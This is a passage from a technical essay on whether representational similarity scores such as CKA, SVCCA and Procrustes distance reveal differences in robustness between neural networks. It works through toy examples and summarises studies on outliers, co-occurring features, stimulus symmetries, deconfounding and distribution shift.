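Agreement on a few inputs can also hide differences that have nothing to do with spikes. *Stimulus symmetries can confound representational similarity analyses* (Pashakhanloo and Zavatone-Veth, 2026) uses a toy model whose inputs are angles on a circle. It has four neurons with preferred angles 90° apart. A neuron's activation is the cosine of the angle between the input and its preferred angle, or zero where the cosine is negative. If the preferred angles start at 30° in one version and 60° in another, both versions produce the same table of pairwise similarities for the inputs 0°, 90°, 180° and 270°, with 1 on the diagonal, 0.43 for neighbouring inputs and 0 for opposite ones. Their CKA on these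 inputs is therefore 1. For the inputs 0° and 45°, however, the similarity is 0.84 in the first version and 0.71 in the second. If the tables agreed for every possible pair of inputs, one representation would be a rotation or reflection of the other, and the two networks would ignore exactly the same changes, but agreement on a finite set of inputs cannot establish this.

The proof uses spikes that nobody trains into networks, so it shows what a score fails to guarantee but not how often trained networks differ in this way. Ordinary training does, however, produce networks that classify images correctly but misclassify inputs very close to them. A standard network that Nanda and colleagues trained on CIFAR-10 classified 95% of clean images correctly, but none of them under adversarial perturbations of Euclidean length up to 1.

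### A fragile network with a score of 0.99

In the proof, the two networks differ only where the input distribution puts no probability. A milder and more realistic case is a direction in which the inputs do vary, but only a little. Let each input be a pair of numbers (*s*, *r*). The signal *s* is +1 or −1 with equal probability and decides the correct class. The noise *r* is independent of *s*, with mean 0 and standard deviation 0.01. Two networks, unrelated to those in the cat and dog example, each have a single neuron and classify by its sign:

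$$A(s,r)=s,\qquad B(s,r)=s+10r .$$

For single neurons, linear CKA is the squared correlation. The variance of *A* is 1, the variance of *B* is 1 + 100 × 0.0001 = 1.01, and their covariance is 1, so

$$\text{CKA}(A,B)=\frac{1^2}{1\times 1.01}\approx 0.99 .$$

The mean canonical correlation is the square root of this, 0.995. Both networks also classify practically every clean input correctly, since *B* errs only if *r* lies ten standard deviations from zero.

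If an attacker moves *r* by 0.11 against the sign of *s*, this does not change the output of *A*, but it changes the output of *B* by 1.1. For an input with *s* = 1 and *r* = 0, the output of *B* drops from 1 to −0.1 and the classification flips. If *r* has a normal distribution, the same move flips *B* on 84% of inputs, and a move of 0.13 flips it on more than 99%. The attacker would have to change *s* by more than 1 to flip *A*.

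The numbers 10 and 0.01 are arbitrary. If *B* computes *s* + *kr* and *r* has standard deviation σ, then CKA is 1/(1 + *k*²σ²), and changing *r* from 0 by 1/*k* brings *B* to its decision boundary.

| Weight *k* on the noise | Standard deviation σ of the noise | Linear CKA with *A* | Change in *r* that brings *B* to its boundary |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.01 | 0.990 | 0.1 |
| 10 | 0.001 | 0.9999 | 0.1 |
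| 100 | 0.001 | 0.990 | 0.01 |
| 0.1 | 1 | 0.990 | 10 |

Between the first two rows, the score moves towards 1 because the probe inputs vary less, although network *B* is the same. The first, third and fourth rows have equal scores, but the distance an attacker has to move *r* differs by a factor of up to a thousand. CKA depends on the product of *k* and σ, whereas robustness to changes in *r* depends only on *k*.

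The score can even be higher for a robust and a fragile network than for two equally fragile ones. A network that computes *s* − 10*r* is as fragile as *B*, although the input changes that fool one make the other more confident. The CKA between these two is (0.99/1.01)², or about 0.96, which is lower than the 0.99 between the robust *A* and the fragile *B*.

Trained networks also contain directions that barely matter on familiar inputs but matter a great deal on others. Friedman, Lampinen and colleagues (2023), in *Interpretability Illusions in the Generalization of Simplified Models*, found an example in two-layer transformers trained on sequences of nested brackets to predict which type of bracket closes next. They simplified part of the second layer, which had 32 dimensions, by keeping only its leading directions on 1,000 training sequences. This resembles the pruning step of SVCCA.

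With only four directions left, the simplified network made nearly the same predictions as the original on sequences whose nesting patterns had appeared in training. On new nesting patterns, the original remained almost perfect, but the simplified network's predictions differed considerably. Friedman and colleagues had therefore removed some directions that the network needed only for the new patterns. They found similar gaps when networks trained on Java code had to complete code in other programming languages. They did not compute similarity scores, but a score that weights directions by their variance on familiar sequences would also give the removed directions little weight.

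High variance is also a poor guide to what a network computes. The 2024 paper *Learned feature representations are biased by complexity, learning order, position, and more* compares small networks trained to output features of differing difficulty. Easy features dominated the representations, so two networks that both computed whether a sum was odd, each over its own two sets of inputs, looked less alike than either did to a network that computed only simple linear features.

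### Features that occur together

Two networks can also score high because they rely on different parts of the picture that usually appear together. In *A Better Metric of Neural Network Similarity*, Jones (2022) imagines one network with a neuron that detects cat ears and another with a neuron that detects cat tails. Photographs that show a cat's tail usually also show its ears, and photographs without a cat show neither, so the two neurons are strongly correlated and CKA is high.

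For example, suppose one neuron outputs 1 when it detects a cat's ears and another outputs 1 when it detects a cat's tail, and both output 0 otherwise. Half of the probe images contain a cat, and in those images the ears and tail are each visible 95% of the time, independently of each other. The correlation between the neurons is then about 0.90 and their CKA is about 0.82. The CKA would be 1 if both parts were visible in every cat image. Yet if a hat hides a cat's ears while its tail is visible, the ear neuron outputs 0 and the tail neuron outputs 1.

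This is mathematically close to the example with *s* and *r*, because the tail neuron equals the ear neuron plus the difference between them, and that difference is almost always zero on the probe images. The two cases differ in the kind of change that exposes the problem. In network *B*, a large weight amplifies a tiny change in the input, as is typical of adversarial examples. The problem with the cat detectors doesn't require a large weight, but it appears only when a whole feature changes, as may happen when the pictures come from a different source. Co-occurring features are therefore mainly a concern for robustness to distribution shift.

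Dujmović, Bowers and colleagues (2022) built such a case with trained networks in *Obstacles to inferring mechanistic similarity using Representational Similarity Analysis*. They used representational similarity analysis, a relative of CKA from neuroscience. One convolutional network learned to classify ordinary CIFAR-10 images. Another learned from copies in which the position of a single pixel indicated the class. The second network relied entirely on that pixel. It classified images perfectly with the pixel and performed near chance without it, whereas the first network did equally well on both versions.

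The similarity between the two networks approached that between two normally trained networks on test images that contained the pixel, but was low on images without it. A researcher who had only the images with the pixel would have concluded that the networks worked alike, although removing the pixel ruined one network's performance and did not affect the other's.

The high score depended on where Dujmović and colleagues placed the pixels. They positioned them so that classes close together in the normal network also had pixels close together in the image. When they placed the pixels without regard to this, the scores were much lower. So with ten classes, two features that both identify the class yield a high score only if they also arrange the classes in a similar way. The researchers consider a similar arrangement likely in practice because categories are nested. Cats and dogs resemble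 each other in shape, colour and texture more than either resembles an aeroplane, so networks that rely on different properties may still arrange the classes similarly.

Jones, Springer and colleagues (2022) report in *If you've trained one you've trained them all* that correlations between features within an image considerably inflate similarity scores in ImageNet networks as well. They distinguish this from an effect found earlier, which involves correlations between images. *Deconfounded Representation Similarity for Comparison of Neural Networks* (2022) describes that earlier effect, in which similar images tend to have similar representations in any network, even one with random weights. Two networks' tables of pairwise similarities can then agree because both partly reproduce the similarities among the inputs.

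### Can other probe inputs solve the problem?

This limitation arguably comes from the inputs rather than the formula. CKA can also be computed on photographs taken in fog, adversarial examples or unusual images such as cats wearing hats, and a drop in the score would then reveal a difference in the representations. The pixel experiment supports this argument, since the low score on images without the pixel exposed the difference.

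The reply also weakens the objection that similarity measures cannot capture invariance. If the probe inputs include a picture and its perturbed copy, each network's table of pairwise similarities has an entry for that pair, which shows whether the network represents the two alike.

However, clean and perturbed inputs have to be in the same matrix for CKA to reflect *B*'s failure. If *r* is moved by 0.2 against the sign of *s* on every probe input, *B* outputs −*s* + 10*r* and misclassifies practically everything, but CKA between *A* and *B* is still 0.99 because linear CKA ignores a reversal of sign. If only half of the inputs are perturbed, the covariances in the clean and perturbed halves cancel out and CKA falls to 0.

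A researcher also has to find the right perturbations. Suppose the noise has 3,072 components, as many as a CIFAR-10 image has values, and *B*'s weights on them form a vector of length 10. A perturbation of length 0.2 in the direction *B* is most sensitive to shifts its output by 2. A random one of the same length typically shifts it by only about 0.04, because the typical effect is divided by the square root of the number of dimensions. Adding random noise to the probe images would therefore leave the score at about 0.99. To find the harmful direction, the researcher has to use the network itself, for instance by following its gradient.

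The researcher is then intervening, as Nanda and colleagues demanded. Their own measure, STIR, applies CKA to inputs produced by a search through one of the networks, so they and the defender of CKA agree about the formula. But the defender's reply doesn't justify the published scores, because nearly all of them come from ordinary images.

A set of ordinary images gives limited evidence about robustness because it does not cover other inputs. Observational data also often mislead because two things that occur together may share a hidden cause. Normally, no hidden cause links a trained image classifier's input to its activations, since the same picture gives the same activations each time and the researcher can choose any picture. The problem does arise for features. A picture of a cat tends to contain both ears and a tail, so observing more ordinary photographs will not show which of the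 two a network uses.

### Measures with a direction

The objection that similarity measures have no direction is too sweeping. PWCCA is already asymmetric. Linear regression, which Kornblith and colleagues included in their comparison, is directional by design. It predicts each neuron of one network from a weighted sum of the other network's neurons and reports the share of variance explained:

$$R^2(X\mid Y)=1-\frac{\min_M\|X-YM\|_F^2}{\|X\|_F^2}.$$

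Kornblith and colleagues removed the asymmetry in their layer-matching test by adding the scores in the two directions together. In their slides, Nanda and colleagues wrote more cautiously that the measures are "generally" not directional.

If a regression fit were perfect for every possible input, so that *f(x)* = *g(x)M*, any change to the input that left *g* the same would also leave *f* the same. *f* would then share all of *g*'s invariances, though *g* need not share all of *f*'s. But a researcher can check the equation only on the probe inputs, where the regression score is again weighted by variance.

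A network that outputs *s* and *r* as two separate neurons responds to changes in both, while network *A* does not respond to changes in *r*. Predicting *A* from the two-neuron network explains 100% of the variance. Predicting the two-neuron network from *A* explains 99.99%, because *r* contributes only 0.0001 to a total variance of 1.0001. The scores differ in the right direction, but only by one part in ten thousand. Between *A* and *B*, the fit is 0.99 in both directions.

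### What smoothness adds

The most serious reply is that networks are not arbitrary functions. If neither network can change quickly, then agreement at a probe input must extend some way around it. The Lipschitz constant of a function is the largest factor by which it can magnify the distance between two inputs. A function *f* is *L*-Lipschitz if

$$\|f(x)-f(x')\|\le L\,\|x-x'\|\quad\text{for all }x,\,x'.$$

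Suppose *f* and *g* are both *L*-Lipschitz and, after the best rotation and rescaling, differ by at most η at a probe input *x*. For any *x′* within distance ε of *x*, go from *f(x′)* to *f(x)*, from there to *g(x)*, and finally to *g(x′)*. The three steps have lengths of at most *L*ε, η and *L*ε, so

$$\|f(x')-g(x')\|\le \eta+2L\varepsilon .$$

A small Lipschitz constant *L* is an exception to the proof above, because it rules out the steep slopes that the proof's spikes need. In the example with *s* and *r*, however, *B* has a Lipschitz constant of about 10. For ε = 0.11 and an input with *r* = 0, where the networks agree exactly, the bound allows them to differ by up to 2.2 after the perturbation, which is enough for opposite classifications. If *B* computed *s* + *r* instead, both networks would have Lipschitz constants of at most 1.41. They could then differ by at most 0.31, and no perturbation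 of size ε could change either network's classification.

A high CKA score also doesn't provide the η in the bound, because the bound depends on the difference at a particular input, whereas the score pools all probe inputs. A network that outputs −*s* on a random one in 400 inputs and *s* on the rest still has a CKA of 0.99 with *A*.

For ordinary networks, *L* is the greater difficulty. *Lipschitz Thinking* (Brau, Piras et al., 2026) explains that almost every network made of standard layers other than attention has a Lipschitz constant, but nobody knows its value after normal training. Multiplying the layers' constants gives an upper bound, usually far above the true value. For twenty layers that can each double a distance, the bound is about a million, which makes η + 2*L*ε too large to rule anything out.

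Some networks have a small *L* by construction. Brau and colleagues describe layers that never increase distances, so a network built from them has an *L* of at most 1. These networks were often criticized for performing poorly on large datasets such as ImageNet. *LipNeXt* (2026) scaled them to billions of parameters. The share of ImageNet images whose classification was correct and provably stable under perturbations of length up to 1 rose by 8% over earlier work.

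But once *L* is known, comparing two networks is no longer necessary. Let $F_1(x)$ and $F_2(x)$ be the highest and second-highest class scores that a network gives an input. For perturbations measured by Euclidean length, Brau and colleagues state that the predicted class cannot change within a distance of

$$\frac{F_1(x)-F_2(x)}{\sqrt2\,L}.$$

This formula uses only quantities from the network itself, and evaluating it takes a single pass of the input. If the gap is 0.5 and *L* is 1, no perturbation smaller than 0.35 can change the prediction, regardless of how any second network behaves. Yang and colleagues proved a similar result that needs *L* only near *x*. The guarantee is only that the prediction stays the same, and that prediction may be wrong.

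Smoothness and robustness are also closely linked in practice. Yang and colleagues found that the training methods that produced the most robust networks also produced the smoothest ones. *RobustBench* (2020), a benchmark for adversarial robustness, compares CIFAR-10 networks with the same architecture, and the standard network was the least smooth at every layer. Across a subset of its robust networks, robust accuracy was clearly related to the local Lipschitz constant of the output layer. So if we know that two networks are smooth enough for the bound to be useful, we already know much of what we hoped to learn from the similarity score. The bound is weakest for standard networks, where the question is still open.

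### Is "no insight" too strong?

A similarity score can help predict robustness even though it does not determine it. The networks people compare come from a few training methods, not from a random draw over all possible functions. A training method may affect both how a network represents ordinary images and how robust it is. If so, the score helps identify the method, which in turn helps predict robustness.

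The results of Nanda and colleagues contain evidence of such traces. They computed CKA on ordinary CIFAR-10 images for the layer before the output. Two standard networks with different starting weights scored 0.97, and two robust ones scored 0.94, but a standard and a robust network scored only 0.54. Anyone who knew these typical values and measured 0.54 between a new network and a known robust one would have good reason to doubt that the new network was robust. Saying that such a score gives "no" insight into robustness is therefore too strong.

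However, the inference depends on such background knowledge. A low score can have many causes other than a difference in robustness, as in the small example of the two equally fragile networks *s* + 10*r* and *s* − 10*r*. A high score is even less informative without a reference network of known robustness. Nanda and colleagues trained standard networks that had a robust accuracy of 0% under perturbations of length up to 1, and robust networks that had about 51%. The standard pair had a similarity score of 0.97 and the robust pair 0.94. Nobody could tell from these scores alone which pair was robust, and a person who took higher similarity as a sign of robustness would choose the wrong pair.

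## When does the score mislead even about the inputs it is given?

Similarity scores can mislead even about the probe inputs used to compute them. Some faults lower the score of two networks that handle every probe input equally well, which may lead a researcher to suspect a difference in robustness that does not exist. Other faults raise the score of networks that have learned very different things, which may hide a real difference in robustness.

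### Moving part of a representation

Davari, Horoi and colleagues (2022), in *Reliability of CKA as a Similarity Measure in Deep Learning*, proved how far linear CKA can fall after a simple change. Take a centred representation matrix *X* and make a copy of it. In the copy, leave a subset *S* of the inputs where they are and move all the others by a distance *c* in one common direction. As *c* grows, the CKA between the original and the copy approaches

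$$\lim_{c\to\infty}\text{CKA}=\frac{\rho}{1-\rho}\cdot\frac{\|\bar x_S\|^2}{\operatorname{mean}\|x\|^2}\cdot\sqrt{d},\qquad d=\frac{\left(\sum_i\lambda_i\right)^2}{\sum_i\lambda_i^2}.$$

- ρ is the share of inputs that stay in place.
- $\bar x_S$ is the average representation of those inputs. The formula divides its squared length by the mean squared length of all the representations, so this ratio is small when the inputs in *S* lie scattered around the centre.
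- *d* is the effective dimension of *X*, and the $\lambda_i$ are the variances along its perpendicular directions. If 25 directions have equal variance and the rest have none, *d* is 25. If one direction holds nearly all the variance, *d* is close to 1.

The formula does not depend on the direction of the move. Once *c* is large, nearly all the variance in the copy lies along a single line, with the moved inputs at one end and the others at the other. CKA weights directions by their variance, so it then measures only how strongly the original representation separates the same two groups.

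The theorem also covers a single outlier, because after centring, moving one input by *c* is the same as moving all the others by *c* in the opposite direction. With 10,000 inputs, ρ/(1 − ρ) is 1/9,999. If the outlier's original representation had an average squared length, the ratio in the middle is 1. With an effective dimension of 25, the limit is then 5/9,999, or about 0.0005, so CKA is practically zero even though the two networks represent 9,999 of the 10,000 inputs in the same way.

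The outlier has to move a long way to change CKA much, though. Distance here is measured in typical lengths, meaning the square root of the mean squared length. With the same numbers, if the outlier moves in a direction in which the representations do not otherwise vary, CKA is 0.999 after a move of 10 typical lengths, 0.70 after 45, and 0.20 after 100. SVCCA is still 1 at a distance of 100 if the original 25 directions have equal variance, because its pruning step keeps all of them. Davari and colleagues also needed fairly large distances when they moved the representations of single images in a network trained on CIFAR-10.

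Moving a whole class has a stronger effect. Davari and colleagues took that network's representations of 10,000 training images at the last layer before the output and fitted linear classifiers that separated the ten classes with about 91% accuracy. They then moved the representations of one class parallel to the classifiers' boundaries, so that none crossed a boundary. The same classifiers were still more than 90% accurate on both versions, but the CKA between the versions quickly fell to around 0. In an actual network, the next layer would produce the same output for both versions if it gave zero weight to the direction of the move.

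Davari and colleagues found the same fault with artificial data. They drew 10,000 points from each of two neighbouring cubes in 1,000 dimensions and moved one cube away from the other. The arrangement within each cube stayed the same, but CKA soon dropped below 0.2. By the theorem, its limit as the distance grows is about 0.11. The RBF kernel gave similar results unless its bandwidth was as narrow as 0.2 times the median distance, and they found that CKA was much less informative in general at that bandwidth.

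All these changes make two representations look too different. Low-variance directions cause the opposite problem. Frances Ding and colleagues showed in 2021 that removing them barely affects CKA, even when it harms accuracy.

### Changing the score without changing the behaviour

Davari and colleagues next tested whether training could move CKA to a chosen value. They started with a small convolutional network trained on CIFAR-10 and trained it further with two objectives. The first kept its outputs close to the original network's, and the second pushed the CKA between every pair of its layers towards a target. Whenever accuracy on validation images fell by more than a set tolerance, the procedure reduced the weight of the second objective.

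They also tested the resulting networks on CIFAR-10-C, a version of the CIFAR-10 test images with added fog, blur, noise and other corruptions.

| Target for linear CKA | Accuracy on CIFAR-10 | Average accuracy on CIFAR-10-C |
|---|---|---|
| None (original network) | 85.9% | 66.0% |
| High between first and last layer | 85.4% | 65.7% |
| High between all layers | 85.5% | 66.0% |
| Low between all layers | 85.4% | 65.5% |

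Davari and colleagues made the chart of a network's CKA scores look like a Christmas tree or a goblin, with accuracy between 85.3% and 85.7%. They also made the charts of wide ResNets match that of a thin one, which removed the patterns that Nguyen and colleagues had associated with wide networks. The ResNets' accuracy changed by at most 0.6 percentage points, but a vision transformer's accuracy fell from 88.7% to 85.2% when the similarity between all its blocks was lowered.

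These scores compare layers within one network, but they also reveal a difference between networks. CKA between the first and last layers can rise from low to high only if the representation in at least one of those layers changes. The original and retrained networks therefore represent the same images differently in at least one layer, although their outputs are nearly the same. In the last hidden layer of the network with high similarity between all layers, Davari and colleagues found that a group of images from one class had moved far away from the rest. Their theorem describes this kind of change, but the training objective did not specify it.

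The last column of the table is direct evidence about robustness to distribution shift. CKA changed a great deal, while average accuracy on corrupted images changed by at most half a percentage point. Davari and colleagues did not report robust accuracy for these networks, so the experiment does not show whether adversarial robustness changed.

Nobody trains networks this way in practice, and Davari and colleagues wrote that some of the changes they studied need not occur in many applications. They urged caution especially when researchers don't know or control how a network was trained, as with networks downloaded from the internet. They recommended using several measures together, but did not want to cast doubt on CKA in general.

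### A few images that dominate the score

Ordinary training can also produce outliers, such as the few test images that cause the block structure. In 2022, Nguyen and colleagues measured how far each image lay along the leading direction of the layers in the block. The value for these few images was orders of magnitude larger than the median.

These dominant images shared a background color, which was blue in one 164-layer ResNet and white in another that differed only in its starting weights. To check that the background was responsible, the researchers filled each image with the color of its top left pixel. In the first network, the plain blue images produced even larger activations than the original photographs, while plain white ones produced much smaller activations. The second network showed the reverse. Leaving out the most dominant 10% of test images removed the block structure in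 all three networks of this size that the researchers examined, and in one of them leaving out 1% was enough.

Dominant images make CKA too high between layers of the block within a network, because the same images dominate all of those layers, and too low between networks. Suppose that 5% of the images dominate a layer in one network, a different 5% dominate the same layer in another, and each group accounts for almost all of the variance in its layer. CKA is then roughly the squared correlation between membership in the two groups, which is (0.05/0.95)², or about 0.003. It stays near this value however similarly the two networks represent the other 90% of the images.

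Good accuracy does not depend on the large activations, although CKA is arguably correct to reflect them, since they are real and the networks do respond to different colours. Nguyen and colleagues trained networks with a penalty that applied whenever a layer's leading direction held more than 20% of the variance. This removed the block structure without reducing accuracy. Training methods that weakened the block structure, including this one, also made separately trained networks more similar to one another. The researchers suggested studying the penalty under distribution shift but did not do so.

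Slightly different probe images do not solve the problem. The block structure of networks trained on CIFAR-10 remained when the researchers computed CKA on corrupted CIFAR-10 images or on CIFAR-100. It changed substantially only with very different images, such as microscope images of tissue.

### Similarity that comes from the images

CKA is often too high in early layers. Davari and colleagues compared three networks of the same design: one trained on CIFAR-10, one trained on the same images with random labels, and one untrained. The early layers of the first network had fairly high CKA with those of the other two. However, the filters in these layers looked completely different across the three networks, and linear classifiers trained on the layers' outputs showed that the features were not equally useful. The classifiers are the better evidence, because filters that look different can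 still carry the same information, mixed differently.

The images can cause such scores, because both networks' tables of pairwise similarities partly reproduce the similarities among the images. In *Deconfounded Representation Similarity for Comparison of Neural Networks*, Cui, Kumar and colleagues made two scrambled versions of an ImageNet-trained ResNet by adding strong random noise to all its weights. On 20 CIFAR-10 images, the first layers of the scrambled networks had a CKA of 0.99. Those of the intact network and a copy trained further on CIFAR-10 scored only 0.95, although one would expect these two networks to share most of their low-level features.

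Their correction removes the part of each table that matches the pixel similarities. If *K* is a network's table and $K^0$ is the table for the raw images, they compute

$$dK=K-\alpha K^0,\qquad \alpha=\frac{\langle K,K^0\rangle}{\langle K^0,K^0\rangle},$$

where α is the multiple of $K^0$ that fits *K* best. The result may no longer be a valid kernel, so they remove its negative eigenvalues and rescale it before computing CKA. With this correction, the scrambled pair scored 0.43 and the related pair 0.72.

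A simplified case shows how much the pixels can contribute to the score. Suppose the two networks' tables are $3K^0+E_1$ and $3K^0+E_2$, where $K^0$, $E_1$ and $E_2$, written as long vectors, have the same length and are mutually perpendicular. The cosine between the tables is 9/10, even though the networks' own contributions, $E_1$ and $E_2$, are perpendicular. Subtracting the pixel part, $3K^0$, from both tables lowers the cosine to 0.

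In a larger experiment, Cui and colleagues compared a ResNet trained on ImageNet with 50 ResNets trained on CIFAR-10, and counted how often the score was clearly higher than for pairs of networks with random weights. In the third and fourth of the network's eight blocks, the plain CKA score was never clearly higher, while the corrected score always was. From the fifth block on, neither score was clearly higher.

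How much the correction helps depends on the random networks used as a baseline. An earlier version of the same paper also used trained networks with shuffled weights. Plain CKA passed against these every time in the third block and 28% of the time in the fourth.

The correction makes a larger difference when a study uses several kinds of data. Cui and colleagues further trained a language model on sentence pairs in English, Spanish, Polish or Russian. They expected the result to be most similar to the original model when the new data were most like English, which made up the largest share of the original training data. The rank correlation between the expected and measured orderings (1 for perfect agreement, −1 for a complete reversal) was −0.23 with plain CKA and 0.72 with the corrected version. They expect both versions to lead to similar conclusions for comparisons on a single dataset.

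### Networks that differ only by a symmetry

Data have a symmetry if a change such as a rotation leaves their distribution the same. Pashakhanloo and Zavatone-Veth showed that a symmetry can make two equally capable networks look too different. Their example is a ring of four neurons with preferred angles 90° apart, starting at any angle φ. For every φ, a weighted sum of the four activations recovers the input exactly if the weights are adjusted to match. So φ doesn't affect how well a network can perform any task that treats all angles alike.

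Changing φ changes the table of pairwise similarities. For the inputs 0°, 90°, 180° and 270°, the similarity between neighbouring inputs is sin φ cos φ. If φ is 0°, each input activates one neuron with strength 1, and neighbours have a similarity of 0. If φ is 45°, each input activates two neurons with strength 0.71 and shares one of them with each neighbour, so neighbours have a similarity of 0.5. The CKA between these two versions is √(2/3), or about 0.82.

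The condition that the task treats all angles alike matters. Suppose a network must distinguish the horizontal inputs, 0° and 180°, from the vertical ones. With φ at 0°, the sum of the first and third activations is 1 for horizontal inputs and 0 for vertical ones. With φ at 45°, no weighted sum separates the two pairs, because the representations of the horizontal inputs have the same sum as those of the vertical inputs. The lower score therefore reflects a real difference for this task.

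More neurons weaken the effect if each still responds to half the circle. As φ varies, the similarity between inputs 90° apart changes by up to 0.5 with four neurons, 0.10 with eight and 0.02 with sixteen. But training can cancel this advantage. In one of the simulations, fifteen neurons gradually lined up in four directions.

Pashakhanloo and Zavatone-Veth found the same effect in networks trained on images. They trained 1,000 small networks to reproduce 180 rotated copies of one handwritten Japanese character. Among those that ended up with 15 active neurons, CKA fell steadily as the difference in φ grew, with a correlation of −0.91. The error in the reproduced images was practically unrelated to φ.

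The correction for pixel similarity does not remove this effect. Rotating all the inputs does not change their pixel similarities to one another, so the correction subtracts the same amount from both networks' similarity tables and the difference between the tables remains.

### Do repaired measures say more about robustness?

Cui and colleagues tested whether their correction makes CKA better at predicting performance under distribution shift. They trained 50 ResNets on CIFAR-10 from different starting weights and chose the one with the highest accuracy on CIFAR-10-C as the reference. They checked whether networks that were less similar to the reference on clean images also differed more from it in accuracy on corrupted images. The rank correlation was 0.139 for plain CKA and 0.145 for the corrected version.

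Both values are low, and the improvement is very small. But the test was hard because the networks differed only in their starting weights. Their accuracy on clean images had a standard deviation of 0.3 percentage points, so there may have been little difference in robustness to predict.

Another repair deals with outliers and shifted groups. Islam, Liu and Sarkar (2025), in *Manifold Approximation leads to Robust Kernel Alignment*, replace CKA's full table with one that records only each input's nearest neighbours. Closer neighbours count for more, and every row has the same total, which limits the influence of any single outlier. The researchers call this method manifold-approximated kernel alignment (MKA) because it follows the curved surface, or manifold, on which they assume the data lie.

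In a repeat of the experiment with two separating clouds of points, CKA fell while MKA settled at a higher, constant value. In a ResNet trained on CIFAR-10, the block structure was fainter with MKA than with CKA and disappeared in the later layers. On a benchmark of six tests for similarity measures, MKA had the best average rank for image networks, but CKA did better for language models.

In the paper's title, "robust" describes scores that stay stable when the shape of the data or the settings of the measure change. None of the main experiments measured accuracy on adversarial or corrupted images. Two of the benchmark's tests involve training that can affect a network's robustness. One checks whether a measure can distinguish networks by how strongly they learned to rely on a misleading shortcut, and the other checks whether it can distinguish them by how much image distortion was used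 in training. Both tests evaluate the similarity measure, not the robustness of the networks.

The proof with the spikes applies to both repairs, because both measures depend only on the probe inputs and their representations. A measure based on neighbours could still detect some differences that barely affect CKA. In the earlier example, network *B* computed *s* + 10*r*, and its dependence on the faint noise *r* made it fragile. Among inputs of the same class, *r* alone determines which are neighbours in *B*, so this noise would affect a comparison of neighbours much more than it affects CKA. But a comparison of neighbours could also lower the score for two networks that are both robust to small changes in the noise. Suppose one computes *s* + 0.1*r* and the other *s* + 0.1*q*, where *q* is a second, independent noise of the same size. Within each class, their neighbours would agree only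 by chance, which would lower the score, although a change of 0.11 in *r* or *q* moves the output by only 0.011.

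## Does similarity on ordinary data predict performance on shifted data?

A similarity score computed on ordinary inputs cannot guarantee anything about shifted inputs, but it could help predict a network's accuracy on them. Testing this requires many networks. Researchers score the networks' similarity on ordinary inputs, measure their accuracy on shifted inputs, and check whether networks with lower similarity scores differ more in accuracy.

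In *Grounding Representation Similarity with Statistical Testing*, Ding, Denain and Steinhardt (2021) tested whether similarity on ordinary data predicts performance on shifted data for language and image networks. They examined linear CKA, PWCCA, two plain averages of canonical correlations and the older orthogonal Procrustes distance. They did not include SVCCA; the most similar measure in the study is the mean canonical correlation.

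The Procrustes distance is what remains between two representation matrices after the best possible rotation or reflection of one of them. For matrices *X* and *Y*, centred and scaled to a Frobenius norm of 1, it is

$$d(X,Y)=\min_{R}\|XR-Y\|_F^2=2-2\,\|Y^{\mathsf T}X\|_* ,$$

where the star marks the nuclear norm, the sum of a matrix's singular values. The numerator of CKA is the sum of the squares of the same singular values, so small ones nearly disappear. Suppose a layer has two directions with singular values 1 and 0.1, and someone deletes the weaker one. CKA between the layer and its reduced copy falls short of 1 by only 0.00005, while the Procrustes distance is about 0.01. In the cat and dog example, networks C and D are both at a Procrustes distance of 0.4 from A. CKA rates D as much more similar to A than C is, and CCA does the opposite.

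### Specificity and sensitivity

Ding and colleagues judged similarity measures as one would a statistical test, by whether they respond to differences that matter (sensitivity) and ignore those that don't (specificity). They began with two informal checks on BERT, a transformer first trained on a large body of text in a stage called pretraining. Its base version has 12 layers of 768 neurons each.

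To test specificity, they compared pairs of BERT models that differed only in their random seed, the number from which a program derives random choices such as the starting weights. One would expect layer 7 of one model to resemble layer 7 of the other, but PWCCA measured the two as further apart than layer 7 was from any other layer of its own model. CKA did better, measuring layer 7 as closer to its counterpart in the other model than to layers 4 or 10 of its own. Procrustes could distinguish layers that were at least four or five apart.

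To test sensitivity, they deleted a layer's principal components, the perpendicular directions that SVCCA also uses, starting with the one of lowest variance. After each deletion, they used each measure to compare the result with the original layer, and trained a linear classifier on what was left to tell positive from negative film reviews. The classifier started at 80% accuracy, and guessing would give 50%. They set each measure's threshold at the average distance between models with different seeds, since a smaller change could be chance variation. The table shows how much they could delete from the last layer before each measure crossed its threshold.

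| Measure | Components deleted at the threshold | Classifier accuracy by then |
|---|---|---|
| PWCCA | about 55% | 75% |
| Procrustes | about 85% | 70% |
| Linear CKA | 97% | 63% |

Ding and colleagues concluded that CKA detects changes only in the top 10 principal components. (Removing 97% of the components, as in the table, leaves about 23 of 768.) The low-variance directions in the earlier examples with *s* and *r* were artificial, but the ones CKA misses here carry information that a classifier uses on ordinary sentences.

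### A benchmark based on accuracy

Both checks rest on intuitions about which differences matter. Ding and colleagues therefore built a benchmark in which measured accuracy decides. Each part of it follows the same steps:

1. Collect representations that differ in some respect, such as the random seed or the layer.
2. Choose as the reference the one with the highest accuracy on some task.
3. For every other representation, record its distance from the reference and the difference in accuracy.
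4. Compute the rank correlation between the two lists, which is 1 if the more distant representation always has the larger accuracy difference.

In some parts, accuracy means the accuracy of a linear classifier trained on the representation and tested on the same kind of data. In others, it means the whole network's accuracy on shifted data, while the distances are still computed only from ordinary data. The shifted language tasks all involve deciding whether one sentence follows from another. The networks learned to do this in a second stage of training (fine-tuning) on MNLI, a collection of sentence pairs.

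The table gives Spearman rank correlations, averaged across layers when the researchers tested more than one. PWCCA is missing for the image networks because their layers had more neurons than there were probe inputs.

| What differed | Accuracy measured on | Procrustes | CKA | PWCCA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT: pretraining seed, layer | Questions and answers, linear classifier | 0.86 | 0.88 | 0.76 |
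| BERT: pretraining seed, layer | Film reviews, linear classifier | 0.89 | 0.91 | 0.83 |
| BERT: pretraining seed, deleted components | Film reviews, linear classifier | 0.86 | 0.75 | 0.87 |
| ResNet: seed, layer | CIFAR-100, linear classifier | 0.49 | 0.51 | – |
| ResNet: seed, layer | House numbers, linear classifier | 0.36 | 0.37 | – |
| BERT: fine-tuning seed | **Shifted:** misleading word overlap | 0.55 | 0.46 | 0.57 |
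| BERT: pretraining and fine-tuning seed | **Shifted:** antonyms | 0.24 | 0.23 | 0.20 |
| BERT: pretraining and fine-tuning seed | **Shifted:** numbers | 0.07 | 0.12 | 0.03 |
| ResNet: seed | **Shifted:** CIFAR-10-C | 0.06 | 0.06 | – |

(For CIFAR-10-C, the paper's summary table swaps two values. The figures here come from its results for individual corruptions.)

The high correlations in the upper rows come from comparing different layers or damaged copies of a layer, which differ greatly in the information a classifier can extract from them. The last four rows concern shifted data, and their correlations range from moderate to almost zero.

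### Where ordinary data did predict shifted accuracy

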